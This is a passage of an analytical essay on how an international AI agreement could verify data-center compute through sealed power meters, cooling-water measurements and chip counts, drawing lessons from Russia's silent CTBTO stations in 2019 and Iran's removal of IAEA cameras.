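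Even with an agreed design, the verifier might build one meter differently, but random selection would put it at risk of being caught. Suppose it brings 20 supposedly identical meters to a site that needs four, and the host picks four at random to install and takes the other 16 apart. If one of the 20 contained a hidden transmitter, there would be an 80 per cent chance that it was among the 16. If four did, the chance that the host would install all of them and find none would be 1 in 4,845. However, the host's engineers might not recognise an alteration inside a microchip. The verifier must watch the chosen meters until it has sealed them, and should add the secret keys only then, so that the host cannot copy the keys.

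Encryption creates another difficulty because the host cannot read what leaves its territory. The IAEA keeps some readings secret for good reason, since an operator who knew an instrument's exact errors could steal small amounts of material without exceeding them. Secrecy matters less for electricity because the host has its own meters. An electricity meter could send signed readings in plain text, which both sides could read but neither could forge. In the 1980s Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, showed that some signature methods leave room for a hidden message, so the two sides would need a method that allows only one valid signature for each reading.

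Under shared custody, neither side can open an instrument or its recordings alone. Iran and the IAEA tried this with camera footage. According to an Iranian official quoted by Iran International, the two would seal the footage jointly, and Iran would not open the cameras without the agency's consent. But Iran kept the recordings on its own territory from February 2021 and never handed them over. The seals may have prevented tampering, but the inspectors still could not watch the footage. Each side should therefore hold its own copy of the recordings from the start.

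### Meters on every feed

The 130 MW site would probably take its power at 110 kilovolts, which is far too high for a meter to measure directly. Instrument transformers produce small copies of the voltage and current for the meter to measure instead. A current transformer with a ratio of 1,000 to 1 turns 700 amperes into 0.7. If the host secretly replaced it with one whose ratio was 2,000 to 1, a sealed meter would report half the real load. Inspectors therefore have to seal the transformers and wires too, or clamp their own sensors around the main conductors. When they return, they can attach a portable reference sensor for a day and compare the readings.

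They would need a meter on every grid connection, generator and battery:

- electricity used = grid supply + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − exports

Good commercial metering equipment might have a total error of about 0.5 per cent. At a load of 130 MW that is 0.65 MW, enough to run 500 H100s, so the accuracy of the meters is hardly a problem. The host could hide much more power by adding a feed that the inspectors don't know about, such as an underground cable or a gas turbine in a closed building.

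Inspectors could detect such a feed by measuring the flow and warming of the cooling water, using the same calculation as the reactor monitor. If the computing equipment produces 100 MW of heat and the water warms by 10 °C, about 2.4 tonnes of water must flow past every second. An estimate with a 5 per cent error would reveal an extra 30 MW but not an extra 3 MW. This method would be far more precise than estimating a site's power from satellite pictures of its fans. Inspectors could also count the chips. The table shows how they might interpret the three measurements together.

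| Load on the known feeds | Load implied by cooling | H100s counted | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 MW | 130 MW | 100,000 | The declaration is accurate |
| 80 MW | 130 MW | 100,000 | A feed or generator has no meter |
| 130 MW | 130 MW | 60,000 | There are more chips, or other heavy equipment, on the property |
| 80 MW | 80 MW | 100,000 | Some chips are idle or running slowly |

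If the three measurements agree, the verifier has good evidence of how much electricity entered the site and can calculate the most computing the site could have done. A site drawing a steady 20 MW would use 43,200 MWh in 90 days. By the earlier estimate of 9,000 MWh for a run of 10^25 FLOP, that is enough electricity for about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Even with a perfectly accurate meter, this figure could be wrong by a factor of two, as could any estimate from energy alone.

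The meter also cannot show what the computing was for. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that the supply current of a single chip can reveal undeclared training, but measuring it requires a sensor at the chip, not at the edge of the site. Even perfect meters at declared sites provide no information about an undeclared data center elsewhere.

### Russia's silent stations

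A host state that cannot alter a meter's readings can still stop inspectors from receiving them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) collects data from more than 300 stations that listen for nuclear tests or sample the air for radioactive particles, and the host countries operate these stations. Russia has seven that sample the air for particles, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019).

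On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Russia's state nuclear company. Many outside analysts think a nuclear-powered cruise missile was involved. Two days later the two nearest particle stations, Dubna and Kirov according to The Barents Observer, stopped sending data. South China Morning Post's *Global network's nuclear sensors in Russia went offline* reports that they stopped just before any particles were likely to reach them. Good Morning America reports that two more stations stopped on 13 August, and that a fifth, at Peleduy in Siberia, was later found to have stopped too.

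The Russian operators blamed "communication and network issues". *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) presents a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently stop transmitting within days of one another. As a rough example, if each of the seven stations were independently out of action one week in 50, at least five would fail in the same week about once in 15 million weeks.

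That calculation assumes the stations fail independently. One fault in a shared communications link could silence five of them at once, which is roughly what Russia claimed. However, Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reports that two stations in the far east, away from the path of the particles, kept working throughout. A shared fault would have had to silence the stations the particles might reach but not these two. That makes a deliberate shutdown the more likely explanation, although nobody has proved it.

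Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, then offered the legal defence that sending the data was entirely voluntary. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The Week's *Is Russia tampering with nuclear radiation sensors?* notes that going offline broke no rule if Ryabkov was right.

By 20 August, Peleduy was working again, as was Bilibino, one of the two stations that had stopped on 13 August, and both were sending their overdue readings. The head of the CTBTO praised the operators' cooperation, but RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019) reports that the CTBTO did not comment that day on the other stations. Signatures can protect readings that arrive late if the station signed them when it took them. But at many such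 stations local staff change the air filters by hand, and a signature cannot prove that a filter was exposed to the right day's air.

### Iran switches off the monitor

The United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and Iran later began to exceed the agreement's limits. According to InvestMacro's *How the world’s nuclear watchdog monitors facilities around the world* (2025), inspectors still verified in April 2021 that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. That June, a drone attack damaged the agency's cameras at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran refused for months to let the agency replace the cameras.

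In June 2022 the countries on the IAEA's board moved to censure Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran says it has turned off 2 U.N. watchdog devices* (2022) reports that Iran responded by turning off cameras on the enrichment monitor and a flow meter. State television described the cameras as "beyond-safeguards", meaning Iran's basic treaty obligations did not require them. According to Crisis Group, Iran's atomic energy organisation complained that the IAEA had mistaken goodwill for a duty. Within days Iran was removing 27 more cameras, which left about 40 in place. The IAEA later said it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and could not reconstruct the missing record.

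Inspectors' access became much worse after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation by law in early July, and the remaining inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station. But by November 2025 Iran had not let them into the bombed enrichment plants, and the agency could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

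### Making a gap count against the host

Supporters of sealed instruments can reply that an interruption is itself a warning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that other states could presume the refusal was hiding a worse one. Outsiders quickly noticed the interruptions in both Russia and Iran. But Russia called its data voluntary and Iran called its cooperation goodwill, so each could deny breaking a promise. The warning in Iran also did not bring the monitoring back, and three years after the cameras came down, the agency knew less about the country's centrifuges than before.

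An AI agreement would have to make supplying meter data mandatory, as with published statistics, but it would also have to set how much downtime the meters are allowed. Requiring them to work 99 per cent of the time would allow 88 hours of missing data a year. The 130 MW site could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 69 hours, so the whole run would fit inside one permitted gap. At 99.9 per cent, the allowance falls to 8.8 hours, enough for about an eighth of the run. The agreement should also limit the length of any single gap.

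Losing the connection to a meter is less serious than losing the measurement, because a meter that keeps recording can still deliver its signed readings later. A treaty could allow a day for late readings, and perhaps two days to replace a broken meter with a sealed spare already on the site. After any longer gap, inspectors should have the right to visit within three days without having to show grounds for suspicion. They could check the seals, recount the chips and read the cooling monitors' stored data. They could not measure the missing electricity afterwards, so they would have to rely mainly on the instruments that kept working.

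The treaty could also count every missing hour as if the site had run at full capacity. American rules for monitoring power-plant chimneys are similar. Plants must replace missing readings with estimates that become more pessimistic the more often the monitor is broken. If a site had a yearly electricity allowance, each missing hour would use some of it up, giving the owner a strong reason to keep the meter working.

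Accidental failures would still be common. If 500 sites each had one meter that broke down for a day once every five years, the verifier would see about 100 gaps a year. With two independent meters at each site, both would fail on the same day only about once every 18 years across all 500 sites. A double failure would then justify an immediate inspection. But the two meters would need separate power supplies and communications links, or the host could blame a shared fault, as Russia did.

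### Substations or sites?

Site meters cover only the places the host has declared. The verifier could look for undeclared data centers by putting meters in the substations that supply whole districts.

| | Meters at declared sites | Meters at substations |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All the electricity entering known sites, including on-site generation | All grid customers in the district, declared or not, but no captive power plants |
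| Number of places in a country like China | Probably hundreds | Tens of thousands |
| What a 10 MW change would look like | Obvious | Easily mistaken for a new factory |
| Who has to accept inspectors | Data-center owners | The grid company, on behalf of nearly everyone |
| Military sensitivity | Low, unless the site serves the armed forces | High, because the readings cover bases and arms factories |

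Substation readings could show an enemy which factories were working extra shifts before a war and which substations to bomb. A host state might also reasonably fear that foreign equipment in its control cabinets could help someone attack the grid. Persuading a government to accept foreign meters at a few hundred data centers would be much easier than persuading it to accept them at its substations.

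The verifier could instead ask to place portable meters at a small number of substations for a few weeks each. Inspectors would do better to choose places where satellites had found large cooling equipment or unexplained power lines than to choose at random. If a country had 20,000 substations and five of them supplied secret sites, inspectors who metered 500 at random in a year would have only a 12 per cent chance of reaching any of the five. The host might turn off a hidden site while the meter was there, but it would then lose weeks of computing, and the load would drop suddenly when the inspectors arrived.

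Military substations are harder to deal with. If the treaty exempts them, a host could supply a secret data center from one, but without an exemption neither government is likely to sign. A sealed meter could report only whether a substation's steady load had risen by more than, say, 50 MW since the treaty began. This would reveal much less than a full record, but it would miss smaller data centers and raise an alarm whenever a base expanded. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when they can. That would at least reduce the number of declared data centers where an inspector's meter also measured a military base's load.
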